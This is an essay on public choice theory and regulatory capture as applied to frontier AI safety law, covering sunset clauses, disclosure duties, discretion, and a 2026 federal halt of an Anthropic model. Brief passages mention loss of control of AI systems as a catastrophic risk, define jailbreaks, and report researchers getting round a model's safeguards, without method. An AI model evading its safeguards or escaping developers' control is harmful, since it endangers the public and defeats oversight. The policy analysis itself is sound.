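# Designing AI rules to resist capture: sunset clauses, narrow mandates, disclosure and independent evaluators

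## What is regulatory capture, and why might AI safety rules invite it?

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry turns a rule or an agency to its own benefit and harms the public. The idea belongs to public choice, a branch of economics most closely associated with James Buchanan, which uses incentives to explain what voters, legislators, officials and lobbies do. Economists first applied the idea of capture to industries such as railways, trucking and oil. In recent years it has become a common objection to proposed AI laws.

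Many of those proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which statutes usually define by the computing power used to train them. Safety advocates want rules that prevent these models from causing catastrophic harm, meaning mass casualties or very large property damage. For example, an attacker might use a model to develop a biological weapon, or developers might lose control of a system. Critics who draw on public choice theory reply that such a law may end up shielding the largest AI companies from competitors or serving the officials who run it. Some safety advocates accept this warning and try to address it in the law's design, with expiry dates, narrow powers, disclosure and outside evaluators.

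### Why industries seek rules

The modern theory dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, treated regulation as a good that industries demand and politicians supply. Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, whereas the usual view at the time was that regulation exists to protect the public. The article made the idea famous, though Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

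Stigler hypothesised that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry. His main example was American oil refiners, who had obtained import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, when $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the refiners just as well. They didn't ask for cash because they would have had to share a subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Similarly, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. In return for such favours, an industry offers a political party the votes and resources it needs.

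Stigler's best evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with the trains. Together the three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license eleven occupations, was weaker. More than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were "not robust". Politics also did not always favour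 the largest firms. The smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8 percent. A fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, starting with the charge that he "overclaims".

Stigler's theory requires an explanation of why the losers tolerate capture, which Mancur Olson had already supplied in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When many people would gain from a campaign, each gains whether or not they contribute, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Unless the group is small, or something compels its members to contribute or rewards them for it, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". The political economist Elinor Ostrom notes that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

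Suppose a proposed AI rule would keep rivals out and let five firms charge more. The firms would gain $500 million a year, or $100 million each, while 300 million users would lose $3 a year each, or $900 million in total. The rule would therefore do $400 million more harm than good each year. Now suppose a $20 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the five firms split the cost evenly, which they could agree to in one meeting, each would pay $4 million for an expected gain of $10 million a year.

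Stopping the campaign would be worth 30 cents a year to each user, or $90 million in total, and a counter-campaign of the same size would cost less than seven cents each. But nobody can collect that money, because a user who pays gains nothing unless millions of others pay too, and if they do, users who don't pay gain just as much. Even finding out that the rule exists would take more than $3 worth of most people's time. So the firms hire lobbyists, and most users never hear of the matter. Olson's entry on collective action in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (2008) calls the typical outcome the "exploitation of the great by the small".

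The prediction changes if some of the losers can organize. Veterinarians were the only occupation in Stigler's sample with a well-defined set of customers. Those customers were livestock farmers, and states with a great deal of livestock were slower to license veterinarians. In the AI example, the losers able to organize could be a few large corporate customers or an investor in the excluded start-ups. The same imbalance can also work against a sound safety rule. If such a rule would cost five firms $500 million a year and spare 300 million people an expected loss of $3 each, the firms have the same reason to organize against it, and the public has the same trouble organizing in its favour.

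Politicians would be embarrassed to vote for a law that plainly served a few firms. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how they avoid the embarrassment. While working at a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations, Yandle had found that people from the affected industries did not always oppose costly rules, and some were afraid of losing them. He explained this using laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, want them too, because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public for supporting a law that also profits the bootleggers. The two groups don't have to conspire, and the Baptists can be entirely sincere. In a 1999 retrospective, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude",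 and it leaves open whether the laws reduce drinking on Sundays.

### Three different worries

Yandle's bootleggers and Stigler's refiners want a rule to exist. Entrenching capture occurs when established firms use a rule to keep rivals out, and it can follow from rules that do some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the high costs more easily than small innovators. The American banking reforms of 2010, meant to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to leave the business.

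In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms weaken a rule or its enforcement. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of a 2014 volume on capture, judge that this is now probably much the more common form. Since Stigler wrote, they argue, agencies devoted to a single industry have become rarer, while rules on health, safety and the environment have multiplied, and firms mostly want relief from such rules. This reasoning applies only partly to AI. A catastrophic-risk law is a safety rule of the newer kind, but an agency that dealt only with AI developers would resemble the older single-industry regulators.

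The third worry is that an agency, or the government behind it, serves itself. Yandle came to believe that regulators look after their own interests by trying to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement costs down and not annoy legislators. They therefore tend to prefer simple, uniform rules, even where these are expensive for everyone else. An official who would be blamed for an AI disaster, but not thanked for a useful model released on time, has a similar reason for caution. Pressure on the agency can also come from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists universities, health care, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the established interests that AI threatens, and warns that a central regulator would have to reckon with them too. Safeguards aimed only at AI companies would not cover these groups.

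How much capture matters depends on how much of a rule's value it destroys. In Moss and Carpenter's formulation, a regulation with benefits B and costs K is worth having if B − K reaches some cutoff η. Capture causes a further loss, C, and is strong if B − K − C < η and weak otherwise. If the cutoff is zero, a hypothetical rule with benefits of $3 billion and costs of $1 billion is worth keeping unless capture causes more than $2 billion in further losses. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and hold that only strong capture can justify abolishing a regulatory regime.

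For frontier AI, B is hard to estimate because nobody has a reliable figure for the value of averting a catastrophe that has not happened. Safety advocates put that value very high. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, describes the danger of advanced systems turning on humanity as one of the "more theoretical" risks in the debate. If that is right, even a modest amount of capture could make a safety law do net harm.

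### The case that AI is especially exposed

R Street has made the critics' argument in Yandle's terms. It grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and says it would be unfair to accuse them of seeking capture. It casts them as the Baptists, whose warnings of grave harm give legislators a moral reason to act and influence which problems and remedies they consider. Large developers can then bend the resulting rules towards their own interests with little political risk. There is already demand for rules. R Street counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in a single year, and cites a Pew poll in which 57 percent of Americans rated the risks of AI to society as high, while 25 percent rated the benefits as high.

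A developer might want regulation partly out of fear, R Street argues, since a company that expects harsh rules has reason to take part when lawmakers write them. R Street thinks competition is probably the stronger motive. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has shifted among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. A rule with a high fixed cost of compliance would relieve some of the competitive pressure on large firms, because they can spread the cost over more sales than small firms can.

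Developers also have the means to influence the rules. Legislators who do not understand frontier models must ask people who do, many of whom work for the dominant companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), citing the work of Thomas Metcalf, lists this knowledge gap, rapid innovation and concentrated resources as conditions that make capture more likely. R Street describes how a company can use its knowledge to help draft legal definitions of developers and users that shift compliance costs onto others. Large companies have also already paid for lobbyists and connections that a small firm would have to build from nothing, and the founders of future firms have no one to represent them.

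However, reliance on industry expertise is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. Moss and Carpenter draw on a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a complex field lean towards industry even when they pursue the public interest, because they need information that only the firms have. The public may still be better off than with a ban or no regulation.

The critics' case also relies on two descriptions of the market that are slightly in tension. Collusion is easiest among a few secure firms, yet R Street calls the market "dynamic and contestable". Both can be true, since five or six leaders are few enough to coordinate and ten challengers are enough to worry them. But the leaders also compete with one another, and a rule that suits one may hurt another. A larger gap in the argument is that concentrated firms with a monopoly on expertise are as well placed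 to block a rule as to shape one. The conditions R Street lists are therefore reasons to expect a great deal of industry influence, but they don't indicate its direction. R Street concludes that private bodies such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters should govern AI risk in place of the state.

### What researchers have found about AI

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers treat a plausible story of capture as proof. The book's closing chapter describes an example. For decades, scholars cited the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band as a classic case of incumbents shutting out competitors. When David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the record, they found essentially no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision.

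Direct evidence on AI is thin. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024. The experts, most of them American, included a congressional staffer, academics, and staff from think tanks and advocacy groups. The researchers approached nobody who was then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. As examples of agenda-setting, the experts mentioned the claim that regulation would make America lose an arms race with China, and companies'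 own published safety policies, which can become the template for a law.

Most of the experts interviewed feared that industry would obtain weak rules or none, which contradicts the usual public story about the direction of its influence. Only three discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said companies were not yet making enough money from their products to be worth protecting. The other thought the worry was irrelevant in an industry where a single training run can cost a billion dollars, presumably because that cost already keeps newcomers out. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time.

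These opinions come from a small, non-random sample, and a panel with more start-up founders might have worried more about barriers to entry. The interviews also took place before any government in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts were describing efforts to influence rules and fears of capture. The remark about unprofitable products may be out of date.

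In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and private meetings to hyping the technology and disregarding existing law. They searched 100 news articles for these patterns and found 249 instances. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation and that it amounts to red tape. This points towards corrosive capture, as the interviews did.

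The figure of 249 should be read with caution. The researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles because they dealt with capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the global AI summits and the negotiation of the EU's AI Act, and 11 of these contained no capture. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second, so the choice of articles made a large difference. Two people read each article separately, and they recorded exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100 before settling their differences by discussion. The list of patterns is also broad. It includes breaches of copyright law, which do not necessarily involve capture. No pattern specifically describes a firm that supports a strict rule to burden its rivals, so the study was unlikely to find much entrenching capture even if it was common.

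Neither study measures how capture affects outcomes. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show how far capture extends or whether it changed any regulation. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public as a result of industry influence, but they collected testimony about the influence rather than measuring the harm. The two studies give some reason to take corrosive capture at least as seriously as entrenching capture, but no basis for estimating how common either is.

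A single rule can also do both kinds of damage. One of Wei's interviewees, a former congressional staffer, suggested that large companies might want to write their existing practices into law. They would then not have to spend any more on safety, while every competitor would have to match those practices.

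## How do advocates of AI safety rules answer the objection?

Advocates who accept the warning reply that capture is a matter of degree, so a rule can be partly captured and still do more good than harm. They add that researchers know many of the channels through which industries gain influence, so a legislature can draft a law that closes those channels instead of having no law. The usual features are a sunset clause, under which the law expires unless the legislature renews it; a narrow mandate, which limits the agency to a short list of subjects and powers; little discretion for officials to decide case by case; disclosure; and evaluators who are independent of the companies.

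Advocates who give this reply accept the critics' account of incentives but propose rules that give firms less reason to lobby. In the earlier example, five firms together stood to gain $500 million a year from a rule that kept rivals out, so each would pay $4 million towards a campaign that raised the rule's chances by ten percentage points. Suppose the proposal were instead a disclosure duty that most rivals could afford to meet, and so was worth only $20 million a year to the five together. The same campaign would bring each firm an expected $400,000 a year, so recovering the $4 million would take ten years. Firms also have less reason to fight a cheap duty. But they would still have reason to fight a strict rule that cost them a great deal, however fairly it treated their rivals.

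### What would prove a charge of capture

The first two steps of the argument come largely from *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss. The book project began in 2010, when scholars advising on capture found too little insight in existing research, according to the Tobin Project's *Preventing Capture*.

In ProMarket, Carpenter writes that the two editors count regulation as captured only if it consistently moves away from the public interest. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, Wallach's review of the book, quotes a fuller version, which adds that the industry must cause this shift through its own intent and action. To prove capture, a critic must therefore show where the public interest lay, that the rule moved away from it towards the industry, and that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it.

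Some well-known evidence fails this test. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission "is, or can be made, of great use to the railroads". Scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it records one interested man's prediction and contains no evidence of what the commission later did. A century later the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they valued the cost as a barrier to newcomers. Inertia, public support, or the difficulty of changing American law would also have led the firms to stop asking.

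People who lose a policy fight also have a motive to allege capture. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, uses 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration to argue that losers and winners apply the label differently.

The test is a good defence against loose accusations but less useful against the public choice objection to AI laws. That objection is a forecast, and nobody can show that a rule has moved away from the public interest before the rule exists. Carpenter also suggests reading the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed. That works for an agency that strays from its statute, but the critics expect AI companies to exert much of their influence earlier, while legislators are still writing the statute.

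The claim that strong capture is rare has a similar problem. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) acknowledge that researchers have great difficulty showing whether capture exists and how far it goes. If capture is hard to detect, a shortage of proven cases is only weak evidence that few cases exist.

### Channels and remedies

Moss and Carpenter think outright bribery is uncommon in the United States. Unspoken bargains, in which a company contributes to a campaign or an official hopes for a job in the industry, are more typical. Sometimes firms need no bargain, because officials have absorbed the industry's outlook and believe that helping the industry helps the public. James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Luigi Zingales describes a less direct route, through academic economists whose advice an agency treats as neutral. These channels matter for AI too. Experts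 interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned influence over academic research, and seven mentioned a form of cultural capture that works through the industry's status.

American government already has some defences against capture. Courts review agencies' decisions, the press reports on them, agencies must publish draft rules for comment, and a White House office checks the costs and benefits of major rules. Contributors to the volume suggest more. An agency could employ devil's advocates to argue against its prevailing view, or consult a wider range of independent experts. The White House office could examine agencies' inaction as well as their actions, which would help against corrosive capture. Legislators could divide oversight of an industry among several regulators, so that a company would have to win over more than one.

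Moss and Carpenter are optimistic mainly because some agencies appear to resist capture better than others. Something probably protects those agencies, but it is harder to say what. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied responses to mining accidents and found that political appointees and public attention to mine safety affected enforcement beyond the industry's own influence, but a legislature cannot create public attention by statute. Christopher Carrigan examined the Minerals Management Service, the offshore drilling regulator that many people blamed for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Some of the pressure in the industry's favour had come from voters and elected legislators, who gave the agency aims that may have conflicted, and rules about officials' contacts with oil companies would not have addressed that pressure.

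### From licences to disclosure

Early proposals for frontier AI paid less attention to resisting capture. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) worried that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that models spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, a duty to register and report, and a way to enforce compliance. Enforcement might mean giving an authority the power to penalise developers. It might also mean requiring a licence to release a model, and perhaps even to develop one.

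"Frontier AI Regulation", a 2023 paper, discussed licensing as an option for governing advanced AI. Licences control entry to an industry, and Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to seek such control. Eight of the paper's 24 authors had ties to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although being listed as an author did not mean endorsing all its claims. The paper acknowledged the risk of capture in one paragraph.

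Two of the authors, Markus Anderljung and Anton Korinek, returned to the subject in Lawfare in January 2024. President Biden had recently ordered developers of the most advanced models to report on them to the government. Anderljung and Korinek called this an important first step but wanted oversight to go much further. They complained that building an apartment building received more public scrutiny than building a frontier model.

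Then came California's SB 1047, a bill on frontier models that set free-market analysts against safety advocates until the governor vetoed it in September 2024. The next month an analyst who had disagreed with a safety advocate about the bill joined forces with him. Dean Ball worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and ran the AI Futures Project. In Time's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), they proposed that:

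- a company should tell the public when it first observes a major new capability in a model, without revealing how it achieved it;
- it should publish the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow;
- it should publish its safety cases, which are its reasons for believing that its models will not cause a catastrophe, with sensitive details removed;
- the law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks, much as SB 1047 would have done.

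The article argues that the public cannot sensibly decide whether to regulate the leading companies' most advanced research, because the companies rarely publish it. It never mentions capture, but the design removes a decision that a captured official could make in a company's favour. Outside scientists read and criticise the safety cases, and no regulator approves them.

*The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses SB 1047 as the template for a hypothetical law. Ball worries about how politics would affect the law once it existed, however well it was drafted. Ball argues that a regulator with power over models "almost guarantees" that many beneficial uses will eventually face obstacles. Ball later co-wrote a proposal, published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), to aim frontier rules at large AI developers rather than at particular models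 or uses, which would spare small rivals the cost of complying.

Disclosure leaves companies with some influence over their own rules. Under the first of the four measures, a company's safety plan determines which capabilities count as major, so a company with a vague plan would have less to disclose. Companies have also supported disclosure. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* proposes publishing safety frameworks and reports on individual models, partly to help policymakers judge whether more regulation is needed. A critic could see this as a large company asking for a rule it already follows. But a company would also be likely to support a rule that was sensible and easy to meet, so Anthropic's support is weak evidence either way.

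### When the regulator is the threat

More recent proposals include more safeguards. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) adapts the banking rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A government coordinator would collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches in the AI systems that companies use internally. Riskier systems would need more testing, tighter controls and more independent audits.

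To prevent capture by industry, Mehta suggests a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public disclosure of private meetings, rule-making panels drawn from several groups, and government staff with enough expertise to check companies' claims. Requirements would be stricter for more capable developers, so that compliance costs don't protect the largest firms from competition, and smaller developers could use free compliance tools.

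Mehta also considers the danger that the coordinator itself will abuse its power, which AI proposals rarely address. Officials could use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force companies to help intelligence services, or punish those out of political favour. Even a voluntary reporting system could pass intact to a hostile government. Mehta would therefore restrict by law what officials can do with the data, keep model weights and user data out of the reports, let courts review major decisions, and add a sunset clause so that the system must "re-earn its mandate". Mehta expects these measures to reduce the danger but not remove it.

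Some of the remedies work against each other. The oversight board meant to restrain the coordinator would have seats for AI companies. Developers would also help set the thresholds at which stricter controls begin, which Mehta hopes will make the thresholds more legitimate and discourage companies from hiding their progress. Yet R Street expects large developers to shift costs onto others mainly through technical definitions.

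The most detailed safeguard concerns a formula. Mehta scores the damage a misaligned model could do as

risk score = C × A × R

where C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. A company that rated its model's autonomy at 0.4 when the true figure was 0.8 would halve its score. Banks have done something similar by choosing favourable assumptions for their internal risk models, and international standards now stop a bank's own total from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes published decision rules that any trained evaluator would apply in the same way, and would have companies disclose the standard score beside their own. All of this is a design for a voluntary pilot, so it has no record to judge.

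### Metcalf's doubts

The philosopher Thomas Metcalf is less hopeful about such measures. In *AI safety and regulatory capture* (*AI & Society*, 2025), he argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture and describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules would probably create. Public support for safety rules does not remove the knowledge gap, rapid innovation and concentrated resources that make capture more likely.

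Metcalf defines capture as powerful organisations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. This is broader than Carpenter and Moss's definition because it also covers organisations outside the regulated industry, such as a government body or an established profession. But Metcalf's definition fits corrosive capture less easily, since a company that gets a safety rule dropped is not obviously using regulation.

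The article then criticises several proposed remedies, including those of Wei and colleagues, who recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, non-industry funding, stricter transparency and ethics rules, and better access to policymakers for civil society. These measures would address most of the channels their interviewees described. However, legislators would have to adopt and fund them, and the companies are already lobbying those legislators.

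Metcalf also reviews Hadfield and Clark's scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), in which governments require developers to buy oversight from private regulators. The obvious difficulty is that these regulators may want to please their customers. *Both eyes open* (2023) argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would still resist capture better than a single public one, but it does not model capture or claim to solve it.

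A remedy that would resist capture may still be impractical. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examine disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. They warn that some technical solutions computer scientists favour may be infeasible or illegal.

### Too much law, or too little

Gregory Dickinson would mostly do without new AI statutes. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that entrench established firms. A recent example is Mississippi's law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply. Dickinson would rely on general law about injury, fraud, contract and crime, which courts apply to everyone and adapt as cases arise. An industry has less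 to gain from lobbying over a rule that also applies to every other industry.

One of Dickinson's points directly challenges the idea of designing capture away. Each procedure that legislators add to discipline an agency makes formal rules slower and legally riskier to produce. Agencies then turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which the public finds harder to follow. Moss and Carpenter credit several of these same procedures, including public comment and cost-benefit review, with keeping capture in check. Beyond some point, extra safeguards could make an agency less accountable.

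General law works less well against catastrophic risk, because courts mostly award damages after the harm. A company worth $50 billion has no more to lose from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $50 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster. This gap is a strong reason for some law that applies beforehand if the safety advocates are right about the risk, but it matters little if catastrophes are as speculative as R Street believes.

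Other critics object that the light version of safety law requires too little. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* describes a growing coalition for transparency that includes the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, but publishing a risk doesn't oblige anyone to reduce it. Kokotajlo has since discussed a much more demanding proposal, Plan A, on a Lawfare podcast. It depends on a deal between the United States and China that both sides could verify. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* considers who should have real-time access to data centres, who should see algorithmic secrets, and how soon outsiders should learn of experiments and training runs. A published safety case with the sensitive parts removed would give outsiders far less access and information.

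A weak rule may also do harm. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. If the law sets a poorly chosen minimum for the second company's safety spending, the first can spend less and rely on the second to make up the difference, and overall safety can fall. Better-chosen requirements increase safety and can leave both companies better off. This result comes from a mathematical model of minimum standards and does not apply directly to disclosure, but it counts against assuming that a weak rule is at worst useless.

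Stronger rules would bring back the risk of capture, because an agency that can stop a training run is more worth capturing than one that can only ask for documents. The historian William Novak describes a similar pattern in Moss and Carpenter's volume. Independent commissions helped reduce corruption in American legislatures, but special interests then tried to influence the commissions. The features proposed for AI laws involve similar trade-offs.

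| Channel of capture | Feature that should close it | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms support duties that small rivals cannot afford | Duties only for the largest developers | Firms lobby over the cut-off, and a small developer with a dangerous model escapes |
| Firms influence the official who approves models | Disclosure in place of pre-approval | Nobody can stop a dangerous release |
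| Firms win favourable case-by-case decisions | Fixed rules and little discretion | Rules fall behind the technology, and firms obey the letter only |
| An agency expands its power or punishes firms out of favour | Narrow mandate, limits on data use, court review | New risks fall outside the law, and firms sue to cause delay |
| Firms or officials who benefit keep an outdated rule alive | Sunset clause | Opponents can end a useful rule by blocking its renewal |
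| Regulators rely on firms for knowledge | Government experts and independent evaluators | Evaluators may rely on firms for fees and access |
| Officials hope for jobs in the industry | Waiting period before they can take one | Agencies find it harder to recruit experts |
| Officials absorb the industry's outlook | Devil's advocates and panels with outside members | Decisions slow down, and other organised interests gain a say |

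## How much discretion should an AI regulator have?

An official with discretion can favour one company over the rest, so companies have good reason to lobby that official. James Buchanan wanted to limit these favours by having people agree on the rules of politics before they know whom the rules will help. But nobody can list in advance all the ways a frontier AI model might go wrong, so a rule written today may fit the next emergency badly.

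### Buchanan on choosing rules

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and Gordon Tullock distinguish choosing a rule from choosing within it. A town that decides to approve new taxes by a two-thirds vote is choosing a rule. When it later votes on a tax, it is choosing within the rule. Buchanan and Tullock ask how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. If the number is k, each member faces a total cost of

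E(k) + D(k)

where E is the harm that others can do to the member without the member's consent, and D is the time and effort of reaching agreement. E falls as k rises, and reaches zero when everyone must agree. D rises with k, steeply towards the end, because the last few people can hold out for a better deal. The best k is the one with the lowest total, and it differs from one type of decision to another. When a decision could badly hurt some members, wide agreement is worth the trouble.

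People who knew they would always be in the majority would want a low k. But a rule governs many later decisions, and Buchanan and Tullock argue that nobody can tell which side of each decision they will be on. In *The Reason of Rules* (1985), Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan call this the veil of uncertainty. The more general a rule is, and the longer people expect it to last, the harder it is for anyone to tilt it in their own favour. Brennan and Buchanan also advise people to choose rules as if officials will serve themselves, because even though many officials don't, the rules have to hold up when one does.

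*Politics by Principle, Not Interest* (1998), by Buchanan and Roger Congleton, adds the generality principle, under which a government must treat everyone alike. Buchanan and Congleton explain it with a two-person game that is easy to adapt to AI. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, and an official can restrict either, both or neither. The table gives hypothetical annual profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

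| | B unrestricted | B restricted |
|---|---|---|
| **A unrestricted** | 6, 6 | 8, 1 |
| **A restricted** | 1, 8 | 4, 4 |

B would gain $2 billion if the official restricted only A, and A would gain as much from the reverse, so both have reason to lobby. Under the generality principle, the official can't restrict only one of them. B could then get A restricted only by accepting the same restriction, which would cost B $2 billion. Neither company would ask for a restriction to gain an advantage, though the official might still impose one on both for safety.

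None of these books is about AI, so applying them to an AI regulator is an inference, and an imperfect one. Legislators can already name most of the companies that a frontier AI law would cover, and those companies can estimate what each clause will cost them. Both groups know much less about who will lead the industry in fifteen years. By Buchanan's reasoning, that uncertainty should make a lasting rule harder to rig than one that expires in three years. Laws that cover only the largest developers are also hard to reconcile with generality. Their supporters can reply that such laws treat equally dangerous models alike, but this is true only if a developer's size is a good guide to how dangerous its models are.

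### Promises that officials have reason to break

Buchanan worried about self-interested officials, but Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a problem with discretion that arises even when officials are well informed and want only the public good. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), they give the example of a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, and the government can discourage building by announcing that it will not pay for dams. But once the houses exist, the best policy is to protect them, and people build there because they foresee this.

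The general argument has two periods. The government chooses policies p₁ and p₂, the public makes decisions d₁ and d₂, and all four affect social welfare, S. The public makes decision d₁ while expecting a certain p₂. When the second period arrives, d₁ is in the past, and a government with discretion chooses p₂ so that

∂S/∂p₂ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂p₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would add a term for the effect of the expected policy on the public's earlier decision:

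(∂d₁/∂p₂) × [∂S/∂d₁ + (∂S/∂d₂)(∂d₂/∂d₁)].

The government does worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by sticking to a plan, unless this term is zero.

The same reasoning can apply to a regulator that threatens to halt unsafe models. Suppose a developer could make a model safe for $200 million. If it releases the model without doing so, the expected harm to the public is $2 billion. But by then, halting the model would cost its users $3 billion. A regulator with discretion would therefore leave the model running. The developer expects this and doesn't spend the $200 million. If it had been certain of a halt, it would have spent the money to protect its sales, and the public would have avoided both the expected harm and the cost of a halt.

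Discretion can also undermine a promise of leniency. Kydland and Prescott give the example of patents, which a government will be tempted to cancel once the inventions exist. An AI regulator might promise that a model that passes its tests can stay on the market, then change its mind after the release. Developers who expected that would have less reason to cooperate with the tests.

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules simple enough that everyone can see when an official breaks them. They would also make the rules slow to change except in emergencies, perhaps with a two-year delay before a new one takes effect. AI regulators would need the power to halt a model mainly in emergencies, so the exception would apply in most of the cases where their discretion matters.

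### Where rules misfire

A rule takes more effort to write than a vague standard, as Louis Kaplow points out in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), because legislators have to work out the answer in advance. The effort is worthwhile when the same situation comes up constantly, as speeding does. It is more often wasted on situations that are rare and varied, as AI catastrophes will probably be if they happen.

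A legislature could, for example, require a regulator to suspend any model that someone has jailbroken, which means getting round the safeguards that stop it from helping with dangerous tasks. Anthropic suspects that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, in which case the regulator would have to suspend every leading model. A legislature could instead forbid the regulator to suspend any model that had passed its tests before release. A model would then stay available even if, a week later, someone discovered a jailbreak that unlocked all its dangerous abilities.

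Central banks face a similar trade-off. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff shows that a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does can credibly promise low inflation, but one who cares only about inflation will respond badly to an unexpected shock. Rogoff's ideal banker therefore gives inflation more weight than the public does while still caring about other goals.

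Legislators can also leave the decision to an official's judgement but fix the procedure, by specifying who may halt a model, what that person must first find, how long the halt lasts and who can overturn it. This is compatible with Buchanan's approach, since a group can choose a rule that grants someone limited discretion. Two events in 2026 show the difference that procedure makes. In June the American government in effect shut down a leading model under a law not written for the purpose, and in July a member of Congress introduced a bill with a detailed procedure for doing so.

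### The Fable 5 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations that used it to defend computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

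Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had got round some of Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). The following evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to block access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both versions for everyone.

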